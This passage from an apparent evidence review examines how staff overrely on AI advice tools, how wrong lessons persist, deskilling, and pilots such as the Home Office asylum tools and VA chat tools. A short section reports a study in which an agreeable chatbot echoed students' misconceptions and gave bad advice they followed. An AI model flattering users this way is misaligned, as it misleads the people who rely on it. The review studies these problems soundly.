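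The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, workers from the same pool scored 83% unaided on the full set of sentences, up from 75%. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the verdict, reasoning and confidence score together made them significantly worse. An organisation that tests its screen on new recruits may therefore learn little about how it affects experienced staff.

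#### Citations and links

People usually recommend citations for advice tools, and the suggestions shown to the caseworkers had none. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether adding them improves accuracy. The law students who used the assistant did well, but all of them had citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed.

Links in a chatbot's answer help only if people open them and find a better answer. In the experiment behind *The Decision to Verify*, each participant answered six questions using a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. The chatbot's answers included links, a button beside the chat opened a Google search for the question, and participants could visit any other page. They still relied too much on the chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, and only 1% of those that weren't AI tools were links from the chatbot.

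Searching the web didn't predict higher accuracy either, although consulting another AI tool did. One reason may be that the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm the mistake. This made the experiment a hard test of web search, but the conditions resemble those in an office where the assistant and the staff search the same outdated pages. The results for web search and other AI tools are correlations, since participants chose what to consult.

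#### Warnings and confidence scores

Jain and colleagues warned participants in several places that the fact-checker's evidence could be misleading and its verdict wrong. People who saw the verdict together with the reasoning still relied on it too much. Every group with AI help saw the warnings, so they may have reduced overreliance, but they didn't prevent it. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research that found warnings have only limited benefits and can make people distrust correct answers too. A warning on every answer also doesn't help an adviser decide which answers to doubt.

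When the fact-checker's verdict was wrong, participants who saw it with a confidence score did significantly worse than people working alone, while those who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse. The scores should have helped, because they varied from one verdict to the next and were fairly accurate, in that higher scores went with more correct verdicts. The screen also described low scores as "low" in words next to the percentage. All 280 sentences had low scores, so participants were relying on verdicts that were labelled as low-confidence. Perhaps they took a figure like 60% as a reason to agree, even though people working alone were right more often than that.

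#### Second answers and second looks

Another idea is to show staff more than one possible answer, so that they have to choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with online participants on 191 difficult questions that the AI model GPT-5-mini was unsure about. They showed participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own accuracy. They gained 17 points on questions the model had got right, but only five on those it had got wrong, which was not a significant improvement, so the second answer did little to help them catch the model's errors.

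The same researchers also measured the most a human check could achieve. On a wider set of difficult questions, the model was wrong about 31% of the time. The participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of combining their answers would have corrected fewer than a third of the model's mistakes. No change to the tool's interface can help a checker who has neither the knowledge nor a good source, though specialist staff would know more about their own field than these participants knew about graduate-level science.

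Staff could also commit to an answer before they see the tool's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which requiring this reduced overreliance. The approach seems most promising for easy questions, which staff would often get right alone and on which a wrong suggestion could lower their accuracy most. On hard questions, the first answer would often be a guess, and recording it would only make the call longer.

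A pause by itself seems to help less. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* had to wait ten seconds before leaving each question, and many still accepted wrong answers. But the delay was meant to ensure they saw the chatbot's answer, and every group had the delay, so this is weak evidence against a pause designed to make people check.

#### The tone of the answer

The wording of a chatbot's advice can also affect whether staff check it. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied 61 community health workers in rural India who help mothers and newborns get care. The workers compared four versions of a WhatsApp chatbot, all with the same health content. They most liked the version that told stories about other health workers, but often trusted its advice even when it was wrong. The version written in the formal voice of the health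 department was their least favorite, yet its tone led them to pause and cross-check advice that seemed inconsistent. These differences grew when official guidance clashed with conditions in the villages.

A friendly manner had a similar effect in *The Decision to Verify*. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used emojis and warm language than when it was neutral. Both results are a concern for organisations that choose tools by asking staff which ones they like. A formal tone doesn't fully solve the problem, because an outdated rule can sound as official as a current one.

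### What the experiments leave out

None of these participants were speaking to a client by telephone. The caseworkers read each client's details from a card. A real caller may make the adviser's job harder by leaving out the fact that decides the case, or may prompt the adviser to check by objecting that a neighbour with the same savings receives the benefit.

The caseworkers also saw the right answer, as one of four or five options. An adviser who types a question into an assistant usually sees only one answer. In that respect, the experiment probably understates how hard it is to resist wrong suggestions at work.

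On the other hand, caseworkers would surely have rejected some of the wrong suggestions if they could have asked a colleague, unless that colleague used the same tool. The experiment didn't allow them to ask colleagues or use Google. When asked how they normally answer clients' questions, about 70% said they got help in person at least once a week, and 63% said they used Google at least once a day. Only 37% said they consulted a policy manual at least once a week, although a current manual would often be the best check.

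Time pressure is easier to assess because the default judgment study includes some evidence about real staff. The students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average about four. Worledge and colleagues also examined 92 requests for default judgment from the court's files. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects that should have stopped the judgment. The students who worked without the assistant, but with a checklist and more time than the attorneys, rejected most of the claims with such defects. Busy staff might therefore gain more from the assistant than the students did, but they would have less time to catch its mistakes.

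The participants had little at stake beyond a small payment. Nobody lost food stamps because of a wrong answer, and no supervisor asked for an explanation. Fear of harming a real person could make staff more careful, but it could also make them more likely to follow the tool's answer so that they could cite it if a decision went wrong.

Finally, the experiments were short. The caseworkers saw 45 suggestions, and even the law students' session lasted four hours, including training. An adviser with a good tool might see hundreds of right answers before a wrong one. The caseworkers who agreed most often were the most likely to agree again, so months of good answers could strengthen the habit of accepting them. But an adviser who discovered one serious mistake might start checking everything. None of these studies followed office staff long enough to show whether either happens.

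## What staff learn from an assistant that is wrong

The caseworkers and law students could see the tool's suggestion when they answered. A new adviser uses a training assistant before speaking to clients, then answers them from memory.

Suppose the advice charity takes on 12 new advisers, and callers ask each of them about the savings limit twice a week. The charity's page shows the old limit until someone corrects it after four weeks. If the advisers look up the limit every time, 96 callers hear the old figure before the correction and none hear it afterwards. But if a training assistant taught them the old limit in their first week, the correction doesn't reach advisers who no longer check the page. If a third of them keep quoting the old figure for the rest of their first six months, another 176 callers will hear it.

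A learned mistake is also hard to catch. An adviser who feels sure of the limit has no reason to ask the assistant, even though it would now give the right answer. The assistant's logs could show which trainees learned the old figure, but not which callers heard it from them.

### Mistakes that outlast the tool

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people repeat an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each sample showed an invented disease. For half the participants, more dark cells than light meant disease; for the other half, more light cells did. After everyone had practised, one group classified 60 samples with labels from a fictitious AI system. The labels were right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten that were 40% dark and 60%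 light.

In the second experiment, 199 people then classified 25 more samples without AI. Those who had used the faulty system got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5% for those who had worked alone throughout. They also put 58% of the samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the system had never labelled, in the category that its mistakes favoured, compared with 43% for the others.

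*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the test but told some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the kind of sample the AI system always got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | Faulty AI | 35% | 18% |
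| 2023, second | No AI | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | Faulty AI | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, third | Faulty AI | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third | Faulty AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third | No AI | 4% | 6% |

The carry-over appeared each time, though its size varied considerably. The benefit of the warning is less certain than the paper's title suggests. In the last experiment, the warned group's 15% did not differ significantly from either the 6% among people who never had AI or the unwarned group's 24%. An earlier experiment in the same paper found a clearer benefit. A warning is worth giving because it takes almost no effort, but it hardly helped while the AI system was still on.

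Noticing the system's mistakes was not enough to keep participants from making errors themselves. In the third experiment of 2023, about 81% of participants noticed some of the system's mistakes. Half of the participants worked alone first, which the researchers had expected to protect them, but their error rate still rose from 7% to 37% when they started using the faulty system.

These results show only that the effect lasts for minutes. The second phase was part of the same session, and in the 2026 study the whole task took 13 or 14 minutes on average. Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", which goes beyond what they measured.

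In another respect, the experiments may understate the problem for training. The participants knew the correct rule and could see the cells, yet some still copied the mistake. A trainee who is told the wrong savings limit doesn't know the correct one and sees nothing on the screen to contradict it. But a single wrong figure, once somebody notices it, is probably easier to correct than a habit of misjudging cases.

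### Good habits persist too

What staff learn from an assistant can also help customers when the assistant is unavailable. Researchers studied customer-service agents whose AI assistant suggested replies based on the conversations of the best agents. During occasional outages, agents who had used the assistant for only a month handled chats not much faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

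Agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start became faster during outages, but those who often ignored them did not. This is a problem for organisations because the employees who learn most from a good assistant would probably also pick up the most mistakes from an outdated one.

The outage evidence doesn't show whether what agents learned was correct, because the researchers could measure only the length of each chat, and an agent who has memorised a wrong answer can deliver it quickly too. Outages were also rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual.

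The study offers some evidence that long use does not make staff more careful, since its agents became less selective about which suggestions they followed. At first, agents with more than a year's experience followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% for those in their first three months, but the gap closed within five months. The most skilled agents increased their use as fast as other agents, although their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

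*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found a similar split. Ratings rose most for the agents who had been in the lowest-rated fifth. In the highest-rated fifth, ratings fell and customers were more likely to come back with the same problem. The agents still had the assistant at the time, so this isn't evidence of lost skill. The decline still matters for training, because new staff often learn from the best agents, and so does an assistant built on those agents' conversations.

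### How many errors learners notice

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its answers. Learners could consult an online textbook and a search engine while working through practice problems. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university, reports that the 177 participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error successfully, although they had a button for doing so and earned a small bonus for using it correctly. The release also reports that learners who met errors answered 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for those with an error-free chatbot.

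Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the drop in scores suggests that most did not notice it. According to Stevens News, some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a sensible way for an expert to save time, but it fails for beginners, who know too little to notice a conflict. Learners who knew less about statistics beforehand also had larger drops in their scores. Even the experienced caseworkers in Los Angeles missed many errors, so a new recruit is likely to catch very few.

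Some kinds of error are easier to spot than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. In one case the feedback brought birds and fish into a question about dogs and cats, which a student would probably notice. Other explanations were convincing but wrong or incomplete, and could "silently" give students a false idea. An outdated rule is also hard to spot, because it was once correct and often comes with a sound explanation.

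An assistant can also agree with trainees' own mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students used two chatbots to find faults in machine-learning models. They corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the more agreeable chatbot and followed its bad advice more often, yet 71% said they noticed no difference between the two. The sample is small, but a recruit who asks an office assistant, "So savings always count, don't they?" could run the same risk.

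#### How often a good tutor errs

Researchers planted the errors that learners met in Li's study. A well-built AI tutor makes far fewer. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a randomised trial in British classrooms, reviewers found five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM. About 95% of students resolved their misconception with either LearnLM or a human tutor, compared with 87% of those who got a pre-written hint. LearnLM's students also did better than both other groups on the next topic.

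On this evidence, a charity that rejected a training assistant because it might make mistakes could leave its recruits worse taught. But at a rate of one error in about 720 messages, a trainee who receives 20 messages a day for six working weeks would still meet slightly less than one error on average. If the errors are random slips, each of the 12 new advisers might pick up a different one, and their colleagues could correct them. But if the assistant teaches from an outdated page, all 12 learn the same mistake. The classroom trial is a poor guide to the risk of outdated material because school topics change less often than benefit rules.

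#### Changing the tutor or the timetable

A follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested two changes to the chatbot. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors of logic, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. A trainee can't use constant doubt, or a warning on every answer, to work out which answers to check.

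Li suggests holding the chatbot back until students have learned the basics. This seems a good plan for advice work, since a recruit who has first read the current manual can compare the assistant's answers with it. Learning the basics first can supply missing knowledge but can't make people use that knowledge. Prior practice did not protect Vicente and Matute's participants, who already knew the rule but seem to have stopped applying it.

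### Loss of skill

Users can also lose skills they stop practising because an assistant does the work for them, even if it teaches them nothing false. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The tool was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

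The share of unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Any loss of skill would have affected patients whose own examinations didn't involve AI, so this would be an unusually remote form of indirect harm.

But the study was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors could explain some of the fall. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which suggests that they mostly missed less dangerous growths, although the study was too small to confirm this.

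A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of an AI tool, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
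|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the tool, but the researchers found no lasting gain once they adjusted for differences between the doctors. The group's unadjusted rate still looked partly improved in the last phase, but three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, which raised the overall rate. With so few examinations from those three, the trial could easily have missed a modest change.

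The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate for adenomas was a 31% fall. A fall that large therefore looks unlikely in Norway, though the two studies counted different growths. The Polish doctors also still had the tool on other days, and might have come to depend on it in a way that ends once the tool is permanently removed.

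There is even less evidence on trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who trained with AI, but it included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Routine AI use may erode skill, but one study is too little evidence to treat the six-point fall as typical.

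None of this applies directly to an advice office. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a visual skill, whereas an adviser needs to find the right page, read it closely and notice when an answer looks odd. If those abilities did fade, clients would suffer most when the assistant was wrong, because the adviser is supposed to catch its mistakes.

### When trainees train others

Recruits eventually become the experienced colleagues whom newer recruits ask for help. The Los Angeles caseworkers often got help in person, so a wrong lesson can spread easily, and withdrawing the tool would not stop it from spreading. A recruit who hears the old savings limit from a trusted colleague can't tell that it came from an AI tool, and the colleague may have forgotten. An investigator would have to think to ask how the colleague learned the rule, much as with the ICE recruits whom a tool sent to the wrong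 course.

None of the studies cited here follows a wrong lesson from a training assistant to even a single customer. Vicente and Matute measured the mistakes people made about invented patients when working unaided, and Li and colleagues measured performance on practice problems. It is reasonable to infer from these results that staff repeat false lessons to clients, but how often they do, and for how long, is unknown.

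The studies also leave out role-play, in which a training assistant plays the client. If the simulated client accepts the old savings limit and thanks the trainee, the trainee could learn that limit as firmly as if the assistant had given it as an answer. The trainee might have even less reason to check the figure, having supplied it.

If the training assistant logs which page each lesson came from, then on the day the page changes the charity can at least list everyone who learned the old limit. It can then ask them to answer the savings question again without the assistant, and see who still gives last year's figure.

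## Pilots, inspections and staff surveys

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has tried two internal tools on real asylum claims. If a decision-maker wrongly refuses a claim, the government may return someone to a country where they face persecution.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses applicants' interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages.

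| | Policy search | Interview summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | October to December | May to June, September to October |
| Staff with the tool | 50 | 60, then 45 |
| Comparison staff | 30 | 15 in each phase |
| Cases logged with the tool | 270 | 334 |
| Cases logged without it | 214 | 95 |
| Average time saved per case | 37 minutes | 23 minutes |

The department ran each pilot in two decision-making units, which it picked because they were available. Staff logged their own cases. Policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when staff wrote the decision. Both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so easier cases probably don't explain the saving. The interview summaries cut transcript review time by 32%, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49.

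To measure quality, reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and recorded the results in Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. They upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse.

#### How much the quality finding shows

In the interview pilot, technical specialists read every summary before decision-makers could use it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The quality check therefore covered only summaries that a specialist had approved. It offers some reassurance that good summaries don't distort decisions, but it can't show what staff would have done with the bad ones, which are the most likely to cause indirect harm.

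The department was right to remove the rejected summaries, since nobody should risk a live asylum claim to test software. But it could have shown those summaries to staff in a trial using closed cases and counted how many mistakes the staff caught.

The evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions reviewed or the share upheld, and a small sample could miss a sizeable change in quality. Calibre is also a doubtful measure of quality. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, 2026) reports Calibre scores for the year to March 2025, which includes both pilots. Reviewers rated only 51% of routinely sampled decisions satisfactory and put 7% in the lowest category, which includes decisions that were probably wrong. Senior caseworkers also checked work on decisions by technical specialists, who had the job of screening the summaries too, and rated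 28% of it satisfactory.

For a later period, inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%. The inspectors couldn't reconcile the two figures.

ICIBI blames poor decisions on rushed recruitment, compressed training and a focus on output, all of which would matter without AI. If only half of decisions were satisfactory before the tools were introduced, a finding of "no effect" means that many decisions stayed about as poor as before.

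The department investigated overreliance by interviewing 11 people who had used the summaries and ten who had used policy search. None of the 11 felt that a summary had influenced a decision. They may well have been sincere, but a decision-maker who never learns that a summary left out an arrest can't report being misled by it. The Los Angeles caseworkers' estimates of their tool's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, so their accounts of whether it had misled them would have been unreliable too.

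Critics of the tools often quote another figure from the pilot, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. This is also weak evidence, because only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase, so 23% is about six people. After the second phase, only six of 45 people answered, and the department left out their responses because there were too few.

#### Reading the transcript

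The department's main defence is that staff read the evidence for themselves. Norris (2026) states in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that decision-makers must read all the evidence specific to a claimant, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted. According to an earlier answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, all caseworkers received training before policy search went live, and the department logs every question they ask it. If the department found an error in a country note, it could use the log to find out who had asked about that country while the error was there.

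The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned lawyers to assess the tools. The resulting *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) argues that it is hard to see how the summaries would save time if staff had to read all the source material carefully to confirm each one. The lawyers suspect that staff rely on the summaries to a material extent.

This is a good argument, but the time saving could have an innocent explanation. Users told the Home Office that the summary acted as a refresher. In ICIBI's survey of decision-makers, 73% said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts the interview also decides the claim. Someone who heard the testimony last week can reasonably get through the transcript faster with a summary beside it, but skimming is riskier for a decision-maker who wasn't at the interview. The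 Home Office doesn't report the time saved separately for these two groups, so the pilot can't settle the dispute.

Staff can also read the whole transcript and still miss a mistake in the summary. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers don't have to verify the tools' output against the original material. Both this and the minister's answer can be true, because someone can read a 50-page transcript without checking the summary against it line by line.

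The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, which made them harder to check. The designers left references out to keep the pilot simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. The lawyers suggest a tool that would instead label the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs that mention torture. Staff would then have to read the applicant's own words. The fact-checking design that worked best in Google DeepMind's experiment similarly showed people the evidence without the AI's verdict.

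The legal opinion is less reliable on some details. The lawyers assume that policy search also lacks references, but pilot users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. They also take the Home Office's quality measure to be a comparison of how many claims each group granted or refused, but the Home Office describes it as a review of the decisions' quality. Their underlying complaint is still valid, because nobody published a measure of whether decision-makers using the tools noticed the relevant facts.

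The applicant is best placed to notice a missing fact, but doesn't see the summary and isn't told that AI was involved. The lawyers propose showing applicants the tools' output before the decision. This would add a step to a slow process, but applicants know things that the transcript may not make clear. It would help less with policy search, because few applicants know what the department's country notes should contain. As Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* points out, those notes are themselves summaries, so a detail can be lost when officials write the note and again when the tool condenses it.

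#### After the rollout

All decision-making units had policy search by July 2025, and the interview summaries went live on 27 April 2026. ICIBI found that the effectiveness and reliability of policy search "varied" but gave no error rate.

In April 2026, a week before the summaries went live, Norris (2026) cited the pilots in *Asylum* when asked about error rates, and added that the Cabinet Office Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods. Freedom of information requests have since produced figures from live use. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July and failed 22% of them. They re-examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. Open Rights Group calls both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

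The comparison is unreliable because the test had changed. Illingworth's blog post *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) quotes the new rules. A summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it two or below for consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail it. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The new test could therefore pass some summaries that the pilot would have rejected and fail others that it would have accepted.

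Even so, about one summary in seven failed after a second look. The pilot was safe because specialists screened every summary before decision-makers used it, but they no longer screen every summary now that the tool has been rolled out.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* puts the share of summaries checked at 0.3%. It divides the 203 checks by an estimated 70,000 cases, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. That estimate looks too high. The whole queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025, so the tool is unlikely to have summarised 70,000 interviews in four months. The true share is probably larger than 0.3%, though still small.

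Staff can report problems to an email inbox. According to Illingworth, the inbox received seven reports in four months, while specialists found 45 failures in only 203 summaries. Employees can't report errors they haven't noticed, and few busy employees will write in about a summary they can ignore.

Policy search now gets even less scrutiny. Norris wrote in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it, but Anna Turley, the next minister responsible, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped, as the Electronic Immigration Network reports. Officials rewrite the notes on applicants' home countries as conditions there change, so a tool that passed its tests in 2025 could fail on a note they rewrote in 2026.

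Saving 23 minutes on a transcript doesn't necessarily shorten an applicant's wait, and it isn't clear that the tools have sped up the system as a whole. Open Rights Group calculates that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing, the size of the queue and the choice of cases also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed decisions down.

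Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The department has promised updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) cites a report that the borders inspector has asked the group for more information while choosing next year's inspection topics. The inspector would not confirm the topics under consideration.

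### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a health service for military veterans. It has given staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. A clinician enters the information with an instruction, and the tool drafts a note or a summary.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) found that VA was encouraging clinical use of these tools without adequate safeguards. Neither of the two tools reviewed could search the web at the time, so their medical information was out of date. VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web.

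Nobody could measure how widely clinicians used the tools, but the inspectors found an app where staff shared prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising care. VA did not evaluate these prompts or their output centrally. A shared prompt can cause correlated errors, as a shared manual can. If 50 nurses copy a prompt that doesn't ask for allergies, all 50 may produce notes that leave them out.

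VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with them. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes something new rather than finding links to existing pages. VA's own policy supports the inspectors. The department was also piloting a specialised tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, which it classed as "high-impact", a category that requires testing and human oversight. Most of the shared clinical prompts asked the chat tools to do much the same job, but the chat tools were not subject to those requirements.

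The leaders' approach had a basis in federal guidance, which told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI. One leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That can work when the person at that level can see the risk. A doctor can check a draft note against a consultation that has just ended, but can't see that colleagues elsewhere are correcting the same mistake every day.

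The inspectors cite an outside study of AI-written clinical notes to indicate the possible error rate. The study found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and classified 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. Omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations, but major errors of both kinds were about equally common, at roughly six or seven per thousand. VA's tools and prompts may produce more or fewer errors.

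#### No recorded harm and no way to record it

The inspectors found a risk to patients but did not document any patient injuries caused by the tools. They searched VA's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI.

That result offers little reassurance, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not identify which records staff had written with AI. Suppose a chat tool leaves a blood thinner out of a patient's summary. A doctor at another clinic sees an ordinary note with a colleague's name on it and prescribes a drug that interacts with the blood thinner. If the patient bleeds, staff will probably report a medication error, which is accurate but leaves out the AI tool's role.

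VA's safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the list of causes but got no formal decision. After the inspectors raised their concerns, the centre planned an AI category and a campaign to teach staff to recognise incidents involving AI. The category will help only if the person filling in the form knows that AI wrote the note, so VA would also need to label AI-written notes.

The department accepted two of the three recommendations outright and the third in principle. It aims to have guidance on permitted clinical uses by April 2027, with performance tests before deployment, continuing monitoring and penalties for misuse. The review relied on documents and interviews with leaders, so it is better evidence about missing controls than about how carefully clinicians check their notes.

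The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through their evidence. They used prompts that colleagues had reviewed and tested, and compared the output with the source material.

### Caddy's missing fifth

Citizens Advice permanently requires supervisors to check every answer from its AI tool, Caddy, a safeguard that the Home Office used only in its pilot. In Caddy's early trial, supervisors approved 80% of the answers without changes.

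DSIT does not report what was wrong with the other 20%, or how many of those answers supervisors edited and how many they rejected. The risk to clients depends heavily on these details, because an answer counts as revised whether the supervisor shortened a rambling paragraph or corrected the savings limit. The published figure is consistent with supervisors protecting ten clients in every 1,000, if one revision in 20 fixed a mistake that would have cost a client money, or 100 in every 1,000, if half did.

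It also doesn't show how many of the approved answers were right. The supervisors judged quality as well as acting as the safeguard, so an error they missed would count among the 80%. An independent expert would have to check a sample of approved answers to find out.

In the randomised trial, advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times as likely to resolve clients' issues. This measures the effect on clients more directly than the advisers' confidence did, but DSIT doesn't explain who decided that an issue was resolved.

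Some advisers wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases, perhaps because of the wait. A checked answer took about four minutes to come back, which is faster than researching and typing one by hand but a long time to keep a caller on the line. An experienced adviser may know as much about a common question as the supervisor, and can open the same links. Supervisors with fewer routine answers to approve could also check the difficult ones more carefully.

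Advisers would probably treat familiar questions as low-risk, even when the source page was out of date. Citizens Advice could instead use its own records to decide which answers advisers can approve themselves. If supervisors had changed almost nothing in the answers on a topic for months, and the source page was still current, advisers could approve those answers while supervisors continued to check a few.

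Nava relies more on caseworkers to check its benefits chatbot, which they tried in a 14-week pilot before the Los Angeles experiment. A pilot shows what caseworkers ask in practice and which answers they complain about, but nobody has marked each answer in advance, so it's hard to count the wrong ones that reached clients. In the experiment, researchers could count wrong answers, but only on questions they had chosen.

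### Fewer errors in Nairobi clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what happened to the people served. The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had an internal tool, AI Consult, that read their notes during the visit and alerted them to possible mistakes, though they could ignore its advice.

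Independent doctors then reviewed a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

The order of work may have helped. AI Consult commented on what the clinician had already written, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers saw a suggestion before they answered. However, the study didn't compare the two arrangements.

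The benefit to patients' health is less certain than the drop in errors. Afterwards, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Many patients at a primary-care clinic recover even after a mistake, so only a very large study could detect a modest benefit. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the research and had an interest in a good result. Still, the independent reviews make the fall in errors more convincing than a survey of satisfied clinicians would have.

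### What staff report about themselves

Surveys cover far more workplaces than pilots do. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

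These figures are good evidence that unchecked use is common, but they count people rather than answers, so they can't be turned into an error rate. Someone who accepted one unchecked paragraph may give the same reply as someone who never checks anything. The survey also covers all kinds of AI, including public chatbots, and an employee who uses one to reword an email has less to check than an adviser quoting a benefit rule.

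The 56% figure for mistakes could overstate or understate harm. Staff can report only the mistakes they know about, so the adviser who quoted the old savings limit would answer in good faith that AI had caused none. An employee who caught an AI tool's error before sending a letter may still count it as a mistake. There is also no comparable figure for work done without AI.

Opinions about a tool's accuracy are weaker evidence still. In July 2025, ICIBI asked 252 asylum decision-makers whether the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information. Excluding those who ticked "not applicable", 52% agreed and 15% disagreed. In the policy search pilot, by comparison, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately. But 138 people gave ICIBI an opinion and only 110 reported having used any AI tool, so at least 28 rated tools they said they hadn't used.

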